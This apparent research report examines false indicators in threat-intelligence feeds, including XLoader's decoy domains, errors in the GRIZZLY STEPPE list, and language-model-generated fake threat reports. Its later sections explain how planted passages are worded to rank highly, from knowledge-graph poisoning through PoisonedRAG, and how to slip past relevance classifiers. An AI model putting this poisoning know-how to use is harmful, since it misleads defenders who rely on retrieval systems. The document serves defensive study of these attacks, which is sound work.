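The same test helps with a disagreement about the Tor attack. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024) described the complaints as reports of failed SSH logins. An outsider could hardly have forged failed logins, because a server can reject a login only after the connection is open. Bourdon's packet captures and the Tor Project's account show SYN packets, which fit the forgery much better. A hosting company that asked for evidence of a login attempt would have had grounds to reject these complaints.

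The stricter rule, which requires a completed connection before an address is blocked, will miss some genuine scanners because they stop as soon as the server replies. Sensors can still record bare SYN packets to measure the volume of scanning without blocking anyone. A completed connection also does not prove that the address's owner had bad intent, since the machine may be infected or many customers may share the address. SecurityWeek reported that, after the criticism, WatchDogCyberDefense had started working on a way to identify forged addresses.

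### How FormBook and XLoader hide their control server

FormBook appeared in 2016 and its developers renamed it XLoader in early 2020, according to Zscaler's *Latest Xloader Obfuscation Methods and Network Protocol* (2026). It steals passwords and browser cookies, sends them to a control server and receives commands in return. Defenders want that server's address as an indicator. They often get it by running the malware in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does, and extracting the domains the malware contacts.

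Each sample of FormBook and early XLoader contained one main web address and a list of 64 other domains. Researchers had assumed that the main address was the control server and the 64 domains were decoys. Bukhteyev and Ladutska (2021), analysts at the security company Check Point, found in *Stealth is never enough, or Revealing Formbook successor's C&C infrastructure* that in XLoader 2.3 the main address was also a decoy and the real server was hidden among the 64. They noticed that most domains differed from sample to sample, while a few recurred in many samples.

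XLoader 2.3 chose 16 of the 64 domains at random, then replaced one with the main address and another with the real server, leaving 14 ordinary decoys. It contacted the 16 in turn at five-second intervals, so each cycle took 80 seconds. It skipped the real server for the first six cycles, or 480 seconds, so a sandbox run of less than eight minutes recorded up to 15 harmless domains and no malicious one. An automated system that listed every domain in that recording would produce only false alarms.

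### The selection arithmetic

XLoader 2.5, which appeared about a month after Check Point published that analysis in August 2021, replaced this fixed delay with random selection. According to Bukhteyev and Ladutska (2022), it again started with a list of 16 domains that included the real server at a random position. Between cycles, the malware replaced the first eight entries with random domains from the list of 64. If the real server was among the last eight entries, the malware contacted it every 80 to 90 seconds. If it was among the first eight, the malware overwrote it, and it returned to the list only when a random draw selected it.

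The malware never overwrote one particular decoy. When that decoy was among the first eight entries, only seven places were left for random domains, so the real server's chance of returning in a given cycle was 7/64, or about 11%. Otherwise it was 8/64. With the lower figure, the chance that it had not returned after n cycles was

miss(n) = (1 − 7/64)ⁿ = (57/64)ⁿ.

Assuming 90 seconds per cycle, this gives:

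| Time | Cycles | Chance that the real server has not returned |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 6 | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 10% |
| 1 hour | 40 | 1% |
| 2 hours | 80 | 0.009% |
| 2.5 hours | 100 | 0.0009%, or about 1 in 107,000 |

The last two rows correct errors in the Check Point analysis, which gives 0.09% for two hours and describes the chance for 2.5 hours as less than one in a million. The figures apply only to the half of launches in which the malware overwrites the real server. They still show why the design suited its developers. An infected computer that stays on for a few hours will almost certainly reach the server, while a sandbox that stops after a few minutes may not.

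Running the sandbox longer makes it more likely to record the real server, but it also records more harmless domains. Each decoy outside the initial 16 is about as likely to appear as the overwritten server, so about half of the other 49 domains will appear within nine minutes. The recording will then contain about 40 of the sample's 65 domains, and at most one of them will be malicious.

XLoader 2.6, from May 2022, contacted the real server in every cycle on 64-bit Windows. On 32-bit systems, which many sandboxes still used, it treated the real server like any decoy. In all the samples they studied, Bukhteyev and Ladutska found 120 real servers among more than 100,000 domains, or about 0.12%.

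Zscaler's March 2026 analysis covers versions up to 8.7. These contain 65 addresses. The malware contacts 16 chosen at random, then repeats this until it has contacted all 65. Each address has about a 25% chance (16/65) of being in the first batch. Zscaler does not specify whether later batches can repeat addresses. If they cannot, five batches cover all 65. If every batch is a fresh draw, the chance of missing a given address after n batches is (49/65)ⁿ, which is 24% after five and 6% after ten. In either case, a complete recording includes the real servers but does not show which addresses are decoys.

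### Separating the real server from the decoys

Zscaler concludes that analysts can identify the real servers only by connecting to every address and checking the reply. XLoader encrypts its traffic with keys derived from the server's address, so an unrelated website is unlikely to return a command that decrypts correctly. A valid reply is therefore strong evidence that a server is real, much like a completed handshake. The lack of a valid reply is weaker evidence that a server is harmless, because in the version that Check Point studied in 2021, the real servers returned an ordinary "404 Not Found" page unless a command was waiting. An analyst who cleared every address that returned such a page could clear a real server.

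Bukhteyev and Ladutska found the real servers partly by counting how often each domain appeared across samples, but XLoader's developers could easily defeat this method by reusing the same decoys. Analysts can also take the malware apart and decrypt its settings without relying on its network traffic. In *Beating XLoader at Speed*, Bukhteyev (2025) considers this the most reliable method, because sandbox traffic from XLoader 8.0 is usually incomplete and noisy. This analysis used to take days of manual work for each new version, and Bukhteyev used ChatGPT to cut much of that work to hours.

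None of these analyses documents an XLoader or FormBook decoy entering a shared feed, though one could plausibly get there from a sandbox recording. In 2021 Bukhteyev and Ladutska warned only that the decoys "may lead some security vendors" to flag legitimate domains by mistake. The developers evidently aimed to hide their own server. If a feed did list a decoy, the developers would have planted the malware's contact with that domain, but the false alarm would be a side effect and the listing an honest mistake by the collector.

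Allowlists would probably give the decoys' owners limited protection. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026, *Indicator of Benignity*) studied customer complaints to a large security vendor about domains it had flagged as malicious. From 2019 to 2024 the vendor accepted 121,073 of these complaints, some about hacked websites whose owners had since cleaned them up. Lists of popular domains, the usual basis for allowlists, could have covered at most about 38% of the reported domains. The study did not look at malware decoys, but many of those also belong to small companies and individuals whose sites are unlikely to be on such lists.

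Raznet's *Attack Without a Hack* describes a case from February 2026 in which security companies treated a domain as a control server because malware contacted it. The domain belonged to MahsaAlert, a platform run by Iranians abroad that sends alerts about protests and arrests. Somebody built working malware with mahsaalert.com as its control server and uploaded it to VirusTotal. This attacker submitted a file that really was malicious, and 52 of 72 scanners correctly flagged it, but the domain it contacted was a false indicator. According to Raznet, dozens of security companies then listed the domain as a control server, and firewalls began to block it.

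MahsaAlert's server answered each of the malware's routine check-ins with the same 1,461-byte home page and rejected all ten apparent attempts to upload data in the 24 hours that Raznet describes. Vendors who checked these replies would have had good reason to doubt the listing. Raznet's account comes from the platform's side, and bases its suggestion that the Iranian state was probably involved mainly on the choice of target and the quality of the malware. Raznet estimated that removing the domain from every feed would take three to six months because each company had its own appeals process, so the platform moved to a new domain.

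## Mistaken indicators in the GRIZZLY STEPPE list

Feeds also pick up harmless addresses without anyone planting them. On 29 December 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI published a report on Russian intelligence services' hacking, which they called GRIZZLY STEPPE. The report came with indicators for defenders to search for, including 876 IP addresses. By the next evening, a newspaper had wrongly reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US power grid, based on a match on one laptop at a Vermont electricity company. Many of the listed addresses belonged to services that anyone could use.

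### From a match to a false news story

The city-owned utility, Burlington Electric Department (2016), said that DHS alerted utilities on the night of 29 December to malware code used in GRIZZLY STEPPE, and that it then scanned all its computers. The next day, an employee checked a Yahoo email account on a laptop, which set off an alert because the laptop had connected to an IP address that the authorities had linked to the Russian operation. The company isolated the laptop and told federal officials.

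Some of those officials told the Washington Post that code associated with the Russian hackers was inside a utility's system. The Post published its story at 7:55 that evening. The utility's general manager said the Post had not contacted the company first, according to WAMC's *Burlington Electric Emphasizes No Threat From Suspicious Activity* (2017).

The company added to the confusion by first announcing that it had "detected the malware" in a single laptop, which had no connection to its grid systems. Over the weekend it changed this to "suspicious Internet traffic". Hackett (2017), in *What the Washington Post's Hacked Electrical Grid Report Got Wrong*, explains that the supposed code was only an internet connection, and that it is unclear whether the officials passed on wrong information or the reporters made false assumptions. DHS and the FBI had warned in their report that some traffic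 from the listed addresses "may correspond to legitimate activity", but the story reached the public without this warning.

Accounts of the correction differ. The Post's follow-up of 2 January, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, states that the Post corrected its story immediately after the utility's statement. According to a timeline quoted in Snopes' *Report Vermont Power Grid Infiltrated by Russian Hackers*, the new headline appeared almost an hour after the statement and the editor's note more than half a day later.

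Investigators did find Neutrino, a package of tools that criminals commonly use to deliver malware, on the laptop. It did not appear to be related to GRIZZLY STEPPE and had not triggered the alert. If the investigators had stopped once they found malware, the discovery would have seemed to confirm the original story.

### What analysts found in the list

The largest identifiable group of addresses belonged to Tor exit nodes, the relays whose addresses websites see instead of the user's. The Intercept's *The U.S. Government Thinks Thousands of Russian Hackers Are Reading My Blog* (2017) compared the list with archived lists of exit nodes going back to September 2014 and found 367 matches, or 42% of the list. A fuller archive from the Tor Project raised the count to 426 historical Tor nodes, or 49%.

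The article's investigation had started with a search of a personal blog's logs, which contained more than 80,000 requests from the listed addresses over 14 months. One was the author's own download, over Tor, of a test file whose web address nobody else knew.

Wordfence's *US Govt Data Shows Russia Used Outdated Ukrainian PHP Malware* (2016) counted only 134 Tor exit nodes, or 15% of the addresses. Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites, looked up each address's registered hostname. This method probably missed nodes that had shut down or whose hostnames did not mention Tor.

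The security company RSA identified 11 addresses of ordinary services in a post on its NetWitness community site. Four belonged to Yahoo, two each to Google and Microsoft, and one each to Twitter, the content-delivery company Akamai and a university webmail server. RSA also listed 135 Tor exit nodes. It told customers to expect false positives from all 146 addresses but left them in its feed, because it did not want to alter a third party's information or remove useful context. Because the list included Yahoo addresses, any organisation whose staff used Yahoo mail could have had the same alert as Burlington Electric.

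Robert Lee, chief executive of the security company Dragos, estimated that more than 30% of the addresses belonged to rented virtual servers, Tor exit nodes, proxies and similar shared services. The Post's follow-up reported that "at least 30 percent" were commonly used servers and quoted Lee elsewhere, so the two figures may not be independent.

Many of the addresses were nevertheless dangerous. Wordfence found that 385 of them had attacked its customers' websites in the previous 60 days, with about 21 million attempts to exploit vulnerabilities and 14 million password guesses. A website owner could have had good reason to block them, but the attacks had no apparent link to Russia. Including an address on the list implied both that it was suspicious and that Russian intelligence had used it, and the attacks were evidence only that it was suspicious.

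Wordfence identified the malware sample as P.A.S. 3.1.0, a tool for controlling hacked websites. Anyone could download it from a site that claimed to be Ukrainian, so here too a match could reveal a real break-in without showing who was responsible.

### Why a bare address invites false alarms

Lee mainly criticized the list for leaving out the information defenders needed to interpret a match. IP addresses change hands, and Lee told the Post that a server Russian spies use one year might belong to "granny's bake shop" the next. Without dates, an analyst who finds a March connection to a listed address cannot tell whether the spies controlled the server at the time.

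Some entries gave only an IP address and a country, without naming the related attacker or malware. Only two of the roughly 30 malicious files came with that kind of context. The list also mixed declassified government data with data from private companies without labeling the source of each entry, so recipients could not give more weight to the better source. The current STIX standard would still allow most of these omissions.

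The missing context matters more for addresses that many people share. Tor had more than 1.5 million daily users at the time, and a connection from an exit node could have come from any of them. A senior DHS official defended the list by arguing that Russian hackers deliberately blend into legitimate traffic, so defenders should search their logs for these addresses. That is a reasonable argument for sharing the addresses, but it doesn't justify treating a match as an attack.

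DHS's *Enhanced Analysis of GRIZZLY STEPPE Activity* (10 February 2017) made this distinction clearly. It noted that most Tor traffic is not GRIZZLY STEPPE activity and that a Tor address in a log is only a reason for administrators to review the related traffic. It also supplied detailed rules for detecting specific malware, but warned that they could still produce false positives and should not be the sole basis for attributing an attack. Lee praised the new analysis.

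### Error rates in other feeds

The GRIZZLY STEPPE list was unusually prominent, and Lee thought it was rushed, but researchers have found errors in routine feeds too. *Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared public and commercial feeds on measures including accuracy, coverage and delay, and concluded that existing data had "significant limitations and challenges" for its intended uses. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022), a later study of attacks by advanced hacking groups, reports that Li, Dunn and colleagues found many false positives and little overlap between most feeds, but it does not give a false-positive rate.

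*TIBlender* (2026) gives a false-positive rate for reports that a system compiled from social media posts, not for entries in a conventional feed. Two security engineers checked 500 reports with indicators that also appeared in public feeds and 500 without. They judged 11 of the reports with such indicators (2.2%) and 9 of those without (1.8%) to be false positives. In 12 of these 20 cases, the system mistook the website of a security company, news outlet or reference source for part of the attack because the original post discussed an article there. A careless reader could make the same mistake when extracting indicators from a threat report.

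Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025), in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, tested three free blocklists against a week of real traffic from a US research and education network. The 890 million response packets contained 1.79 million different domain names. One list would have blocked 27 of these names, another 2,907 and the third 236. No name was on all three lists, and one curator consistently blocked a frequently requested domain that another took care not to block. The researchers did not determine which entries were wrong, which would have been difficult because the lists seldom explained why a domain was there.

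Feeds also miss real threats. *BotScan* (2026) describes a method for finding live machines in botnets (networks of hijacked devices) by probing them directly. Its developers looked up the addresses of 382 such machines (183 control servers and 199 members of peer-to-peer botnets) in three well-known services.

| Service | Malicious | Benign | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 300 | 6 | 76 |
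| URLhaus | 267 | – | 115 |
| IBM X-Force | 80 | 302 | – |

Some of the 302 addresses counted as benign under X-Force may reflect gaps in X-Force's data, because the researchers labelled an address benign whenever its risk score was 1.0 or lower, or its recorded behaviour was not malware, spam or scanning. The VirusTotal figure leans towards malicious, since a flag from one vendor was enough for an address to count.

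### How a few wrong entries produce most of the alerts

An error rate of 2% may sound tolerable, but it counts items, whereas analysts have to deal with alerts. A wrong entry for a popular service can produce far more alerts than a correct entry for an obscure malicious server. Let w be the share of entries that are wrong, a the average number of alerts per wrong entry each month, and b the average per correct entry. The share of alerts that are false is then

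false share = w·a / (w·a + (1 − w)·b).

For example, assume that RSA's 11 ordinary services were the only wrong entries among the 876 addresses, which makes w about 1.3%. Suppose that a company's staff trigger 100 alerts a month for each of the 11, while each of the other 865 addresses produces one alert every five months. The alert rates are invented, but the calculation shows how much they matter:

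- Wrong entries: 11 × 100 = 1,100 alerts
- Correct entries: 865 × 0.2 = 173 alerts
- False share: 1,100 / 1,273 ≈ 86%

False alerts outnumber correct ones when a wrong entry produces more than 865/11, or about 79, times as many alerts as a correct entry. A webmail server that staff use every day could easily exceed that ratio. Removing the 11 wrong entries would eliminate 86% of the alerts without losing any correct ones.

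An attacker trying to swamp a SOC would therefore need to plant only a few entries for popular services, although the flood of alerts would also help analysts find the false entries. An entry for a small company's website would be much harder to notice. Most subscribers would never see a match, but those who did business with the company would lose access to its website.

### Telling planted entries from mistaken ones

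Analysts who know that an entry is wrong can seldom tell from the entry whether somebody planted it. The GRIZZLY STEPPE list contained Tor addresses, apparently because hackers had used Tor. The forged scans of 2024 could also have put Tor addresses on a blocklist, and the entries would have looked the same. The forgers mostly targeted non-exit relays, which is a clue, but an analyst would have to look up each relay's type in Tor's records. The government's list also contained addresses belonging to Yahoo, Google and Microsoft. These would have been ideal for wasting defenders' time, but nothing suggests that anyone planted them.

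Comparing feeds is of limited help in finding false indicators. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites earlier research by Bouwman and colleagues, who had full access to the paid feeds of two leading vendors and found an overlap of only 2.5–4.0% for the attackers that the vendors tracked. It is therefore normal for an entry to appear in just one feed. In the *TIBlender* audit, reports whose indicators were missing from public feeds were no less accurate than the others. Discarding every address that X-Force did not rate as malicious would have removed 302 of the 382 botnet addresses in the *BotScan* comparison.

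Another approach is to score the contributors. Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Free Riding*, proposed several measures of quality, including correctness:

correctness = number of labels that match a trusted reference set / number of labels checked.

If an item is not in the reference set, a machine-learning model predicts its label from similar items. The method can identify members who contribute poor data, but a low score could mean that a contributor is careless, is malicious, or has noticed a threat that the reference set does not yet include. A patient attacker could also submit 99 correct indicators and one false one, and score 99%. A companion paper, *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (Mohaisen, Al-Ibrahim and colleagues, 2017), argued that designers of sharing systems should plan for malicious members, although its main concern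 was misuse of shared data.

In the earlier cases, the best evidence that entries were planted came from outside the entries themselves. Microsoft had the altered files, and the relay operators had packet captures. A subscriber who receives only a list of addresses has neither, but can still remove an entry that turns out to be harmless.

Error rates are just as uninformative about intent. If 2% of a feed's 100,000 entries were honest mistakes, 20 planted entries would raise the error rate only to 2.02%. Even an accurate error rate would therefore be almost no help in estimating how many false entries somebody had planted.

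## Fabricated threat reports

A false indicator misleads defenders about one address or file, but a false threat report can also misstate who carried out an attack, how it worked and which software it affected. Software can extract the report's indicators into a feed, and a RAG system can retrieve its text from a knowledge base, so one fabricated report could reach both. Researchers have shown that language models can write convincing false reports. The best-documented fabrications outside the laboratory are criminals' false claims to have stolen data.

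### Fake reports from GPT-2

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues used a language model to write fake threat reports and tested them on people and on software. Researchers already worried that false intelligence could mislead automated defences, and the paper cites earlier work on scoring the credibility of incoming reports. Ranade, Piplai and colleagues added a way to automate the writing of fake reports.

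The researchers further trained GPT-2, a small public model, on 500 security news articles, 500 technical reports on advanced hacking groups and 16,000 vulnerability records. They then gave it the first sentence of a real text and let it write the rest. One result began with the true statement that APT41 is a state-sponsored espionage group, then placed the Chinese group in Moscow. Another named a real WordPress plugin but gave the wrong version and the wrong type of attack.

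Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience then each labelled 28 real and 28 generated texts as true or fake. None of them received both a real text and the fake based on it, and none could use a search engine. They labelled generated texts as true in 220 of 280 judgements (78.6%).

They also accepted real texts in only 206 of 280 judgements (73.6%). They were therefore calling about three-quarters of everything true, whether it was or not. Their overall accuracy was

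(206 + 60) / 560 = 47.5%,

where 60 is the number of times they correctly rejected a generated text. Ranade and colleagues also give an accuracy of 36.8%, which conflicts with their own counts. Ranade's summary for a security news outlet, The CyberWire's *Misinformation risk and the security community* (2021), repeats the wrong figure.

The test was small, and in some ways it was hard on the participants. Some generated texts mixed true and false statements, so a reader who called one true was partly right. Participants were also not allowed to search, as an analyst normally would, and a quick search would have shown that APT41 is not Russian. On the other hand, GPT-2 is primitive by today's standards. The fakes the professionals caught contained more language errors than those they missed, and current models make few such errors.

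### From a false sentence to a false answer

Ranade and colleagues also fed fake text to software that builds a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a hacking campaign and its techniques. Their example was about the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers broke into many organisations through a supplier of network-monitoring software. The fake text claimed that the attack involved a user clicking an icon to connect a "service page" to a target.

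One part of the software identified the campaign and the supposed techniques, and another identified how they were related. The graph then falsely listed "clicks an icon" and "connect the service page" as techniques used in the SolarWinds hack. When the researchers asked the graph for the hack's techniques, it returned these two along with two from genuine reports. A search for campaigns that had used "clicks an icon" returned the SolarWinds hack.

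Ranade and colleagues call this a data poisoning attack, but they did not retrain a model in this demonstration, and deleting the false facts from the graph would have corrected the answers. The experiment is therefore a closer precedent for knowledge-base poisoning than the term "data poisoning" suggests.

This is still only one worked example. The researchers put the fake text into their own software, so the result does not show how often such a system would pick up a fake from the web or how often a fake would change an answer. They also did not write the text to rank highly for a chosen question, which the later PoisonedRAG attack does.

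### Recognising generated reports

Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025), in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, ran a similar test with TinyLlama, a newer small model that they adapted on a personal computer with one graphics card. Ten analysts and 11 cybersecurity students judged whether 100 texts were human-written or generated, not whether they were true. Half of the texts were real, and the other half were among the most realistic that the model had produced. The participants' average accuracy was 49.95%. The analysts scored between 47% and 57%, and the students between 40% and 61%.

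| Study | Label | Share of generated texts given this label | Share of real texts given this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranade and colleagues | True | 78.6% | 73.6% |
| Pietrzak and colleagues | Human-written | 57.3% | 57.2% |

In both studies, participants could not tell the fake texts from the real ones. Those in the 2025 study identified a larger share of the fakes (first column of percentages) only because they were more suspicious of all the texts, including the real ones (second column).

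The evidence on people outside the profession comes from Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected*. They trained a language model on security texts and had crowdsourced annotators judge its output. The annotators could not distinguish generated reports from genuine ones, whether or not they had a background in computer science. Such a background is not the same as experience with threat intelligence, so the findings about specialists come only from the 20 professionals in the other two studies.

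People may be better at judging whether a text is true than at judging who wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of general AI-written content, participants correctly judged the origin of false AI-written texts 58.6% of the time and their truthfulness 75.1% of the time. For truthful AI-written texts, the figures were 44.6% and 65.8%. Technical claims about malware may be harder to judge, as the poor results in Ranade's true-or-false test suggest. *Interrupting the Chain* also warns that accurate AI-written texts could build up a source's credibility before it publishes a fabrication. A contributor could do much the same by submitting 99 correct indicators before a false one.

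Huang and colleagues also benchmarked several automatic methods for detecting fake reports and released their dataset. Pietrzak and colleagues built their own detector, and its accuracy depended heavily on the texts it was tested on. It was 98.5% accurate on test data that resembled its training data and 88.5% accurate on texts from a version of TinyLlama without the extra security training. On the 100 texts from the human test, it caught all 50 generated ones but also flagged 16 of the 50 real ones, for an accuracy of 84%.

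The detector would be hard to use where fakes are rare because it flags 32% of real texts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming reports are fake. The detector catches all 100, but it also flags 0.32 × 9,900 = 3,168 real reports, so only about 3% of its warnings are correct. The 32% comes from a deliberately difficult set, so the rate on ordinary reports would probably be lower.

Among general-purpose models tested on the same 100 texts, ChatGPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Llama 4 66%, Claude Sonnet 4 85% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%. Newer models may do better. But even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not reliably identify false reports, because a security company can use a language model to write an accurate report and an attacker can write a false one by hand.

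### Getting past a relevance filter

Some intelligence systems collect posts from social media and forums because warnings can appear there before they reach official databases. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) cites research that found security-relevant tweets posted up to 148 days before the official US vulnerability database disclosed the problem. Most posts are not about security, so these systems use a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to select the ones that are.

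Shafee and colleagues tried to get irrelevant text through this filter:

1. They took 11,074 real tweets about security and used a language model to find the three words in each that mattered most for classification.
2. They had ChatGPT-4o keep the look of the tweet but change its subject to something harmless. In one example, a notice about a serious software vulnerability became a notice about a system upgrade, with a similar-looking reference number and a "performance rating" of 10/10.
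3. They revised their instructions to the model over five rounds, checking the results against a specialised classifier.
4. Three analysts, who knew that the texts were fake, removed 1,340 that did not resemble security text.

The specialised classifier accepted 9,402 of the remaining 9,734 texts as security-related. The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant texts that it wrongly accepted:

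9,402 / 9,734 ≈ 97%.

Counting the removed texts as failures would lower the rate to about 85% (9,402 of 11,074). An attacker could also discard weak texts before posting, but would have to do the same sorting by hand. When used as the classifier, ChatGPT-4o accepted 75% of the texts, even though it had written them, and GPT-5-mini accepted 68%. The researchers had refined their instructions against the specialised classifier, which may explain part of its higher rate. Acceptance rates were similar for texts based on longer passages from threat reports, at 96% for the specialised classifier, 76% for ChatGPT-4o and 69% for GPT-5-mini.

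These rates measure how often texts pass the filter, not how much they harm people who rely on the system. The upgrade notice, for example, makes no false claim about an attack. It would waste some of an analyst's time if it got through, but the analyst may well discard it at once. The filter also checks whether a text is about security, not whether it is true, so it is working correctly when it accepts a completely false report about a real vulnerability.

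In another part of the same study, Shafee and colleagues made 23,547 texts by replacing details such as product names and version numbers in real security tweets with details from other tweets. Many of the resulting claims would be false, but the specialised classifier accepted 82% of the texts, and the researchers counted these decisions as correct. This result is more relevant than the 97% to someone trying to plant a false report. It suggests that the filter would be little obstacle, but it doesn't show whether anyone would believe the report.

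The study comes closest to measuring harm in a retraining test. The researchers gradually added the 9,402 accepted texts to the classifier's training data, wrongly labelled as security-related. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of relevant texts it finds with the share of its selections that are relevant, stayed above 0.90 until 4,500 texts had been added. With all 9,402, the score fell to 0.57 and the classifier missed about half of the genuine security texts. This is training-data poisoning, and the test assumes that analysts would confirm every fake text as a real alert, although the three analysts in the study had judged only whether the texts resembled security writing.

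### False claims of data breaches

Criminals have their own reasons to publish false reports. In January 2024, someone on a hacking forum offered what they said were the records of nearly 50 million customers of the car rental company Europcar. A threat-intelligence service alerted the company to the advertisement, according to The Siasat Daily's *Hackers likely used ChatGPT to create fake data breach*. HackManac, which tracks claimed cyberattacks, also listed the alleged breach.

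Europcar found that the addresses in the sample did not exist, the ZIP codes did not match the states, and none of the email addresses were in its database. PC Gamer's *No honour among thieves as ChatGPT used to create fake leak* reports that HackManac then marked the claim as false and removed it. Europcar thought ChatGPT had probably generated the data, but ITPro's *Nearly 50 million Europcar customer records put up for sale* reports that experts disagreed about whether AI was involved. The records were false either way, but only Europcar could show this by checking them against its database.

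A larger case began in late January 2026, when a new ransomware group called 0APT listed more than 200 supposed victims in about a week. GuidePoint Security's *GRITREP* (2026) found that the list mixed invented company names with real organisations that the group had not breached. At least two of the named organisations investigated and found no intrusion. Intel 471's *Likely fake ransomware operator 0APT causes panic* (2026) found no useful data in the "stolen" files it examined. By then, the claims had reportedly led some companies to start responding to incidents that never happened.

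More than a week after 0APT appeared, some threat-intelligence sources were still calling it "an emerging sophisticated ransomware group". GuidePoint Security suspected that the cause was unchecked AI-generated content or poor quality control. In April, a rival group called KryBit broke into 0APT's servers and published its logs. According to Halcyon's *0APT vs KryBit* (2026), the logs confirmed that 0APT had fabricated all 190-plus of its original victims. KryBit had an obvious motive to embarrass 0APT, but the logs fit what the security companies had already found.

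0APT made the false claims deliberately, but probably not to corrupt threat intelligence. GuidePoint Security thought the group might have wanted to extort companies that could not check whether they had been breached, or to cheat other criminals. An early version of 0APT's website asked recruits for a deposit of one bitcoin. If so, the false entries in intelligence sources were a side effect, as a listing of one of XLoader's decoy domains would be.

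An analyst who treats a false victim list as proof that a group is harmless could overlook a real threat. Halcyon found that 0APT, despite its false victim list, had working programs for encrypting files on Windows and Linux. CyberScoop reported that two earlier groups, Babuk2 and FunkSec, had started with unsupported claims and later had confirmed victims.

One remedy is to check a claim before adding it to a database. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their details have appeared in a data breach. In *Data breach claims are often poorly researched, unsubstantiated and ultimately fake*, he recalls investigating tens of millions of records supposedly stolen from the dating service Zoosk. He left them out of the service because the breach was not genuine and publishing it would have unfairly implicated the company. But vetting takes time, and a company facing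 a real breach needs to hear about it quickly.

### Why few cases are public

Shafee and colleagues observe that victims rarely disclose confirmed cases in which an adversary poisoned a threat-intelligence platform. This is their impression of the field, not a measurement. Disclosures may be rare because such attacks are rare, or because they happen without becoming public.

Organisations have good reasons to keep quiet about security incidents. Dunnett, Pal and Jadidi (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing*, explain that a company that reports an incident may lose customers, see its share price fall or reveal weaknesses to competitors. An intelligence provider would have even more to lose, because its customers pay for accurate information. It may also mistake a planted report for an honest error and delete it without recognising the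 attack.

A simple calculation shows how much the silence can tell us. For a case to become public, somebody must notice the false report, recognise that it was planted and disclose it. Suppose that the chances of these steps are 20%, 25% and 10%. The chance that any one attack becomes public is then

s = 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.005.

If the attacks are independent, the chance that none of N attacks becomes public is (1 − s)ᴺ. This is about 61% for 100 attacks, so hearing of none would be unsurprising, and about 0.7% for 1,000 attacks. The three percentages are invented, but with any fixed values, a lack of public reports is stronger evidence against very frequent attacks than against occasional ones.

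The chance of disclosure also depends on the kind of damage. Microsoft learned of the altered files after its antivirus software flagged a printer installer on customers' computers, and MahsaAlert's operators could see firewalls blocking their site. When a fabricated report leads an analyst to ignore a malicious domain, there is no alert. The analyst might discover the mistake only after a break-in, if somebody traces the decision back to the report.

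## PoisonedRAG and a test on an intrusion-analysis tool

Ranade and colleagues fed their fake report to the software themselves. An outsider who attacks a RAG system has a harder task, because the false passage has to outrank thousands or millions of others for a question that somebody asks. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, developed a general method for getting a false passage retrieved and then into the answer. They posted it in February 2024 and published it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. Poisoning has since become the largest topic in research on RAG security, with 28.4% of the literature surveyed by Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

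### The two conditions

The attacker chooses a target question q and a false target answer t. They can add a few passages to the knowledge base, but they cannot read it or query the language model that will answer. Let D be the genuine passages, P the planted ones, and R(q, D ∪ P) the top-k passages that the system retrieves from both. Each planted passage p should meet two conditions:

- Retrieval condition: p ∈ R(q, D ∪ P)
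- Generation condition: LLM(q, {p}) = t

The retrieval condition requires p to be among the top k retrieved passages. The generation condition requires the model to answer t when p is the only passage it is given. The generation condition is easier to meet than the attacker's actual goal, because in practice the model also receives other passages, some of which may contain the correct answer.

The conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but it contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted bare questions as a comparison, the system retrieved all of them but gave the target answer only 2–6% of the time. They therefore built each passage from two parts,

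p = s + i,

where s earns the high rank and i states the false answer in plausible prose. A language model wrote i, in about 30 words. The researchers tested each draft by asking a model the target question with only that draft as context, and requested a new draft if the answer was wrong for their purposes. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

How they wrote s depended on what the attacker knows about the retriever, the component that embeds and ranks the passages. An attacker without access to it simply uses the question as s. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters, for instance because the system uses a public embedding model, can search for better wording:

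s = the text s′ that maximises sim(f(q), g(s′ + i)).

Here f and g turn questions and passages into embeddings, and sim measures their similarity. The search took about 26 seconds per passage. In the published examples, it left a string of garbled words at the start of the passage, which a human reader would notice.

### One question through the ranking

One test question was which mineral is most stable at the Earth's surface. The correct answer is quartz, and the target answer was diamond. Suppose, using invented vectors, that the question's embedding is (1, 0) and k = 2. A passage's cosine similarity to the question is then the first entry of the passage's embedding divided by that embedding's length.

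| Passage | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Article on weathering that names quartz | (12, 5) | 12/13 ≈ 0.92 |
| Textbook page on quartz | (4, 3) | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| False statement about diamond | (3, 4) | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The false statement ranks third, so the model never sees it. The attacker now puts the question in front of it. Suppose that the combined passage's embedding points midway between those of its two parts. Scaled to length 1, these are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which add up to (1.6, 0.8). The new similarity is

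1.6 / √(1.6² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.89.

The passage moves up to second place and pushes out the textbook page. The model then receives one passage that supports quartz and one that supports diamond.

Real embedding models do not average so neatly, but the effect is similar. On one dataset, the system retrieved 48% of the planted passages when they contained only the false statement, with nothing added to improve their rank, and 96% when they began with the question. Adding the question raised the share of questions that received the target answer from 69% to 97%.

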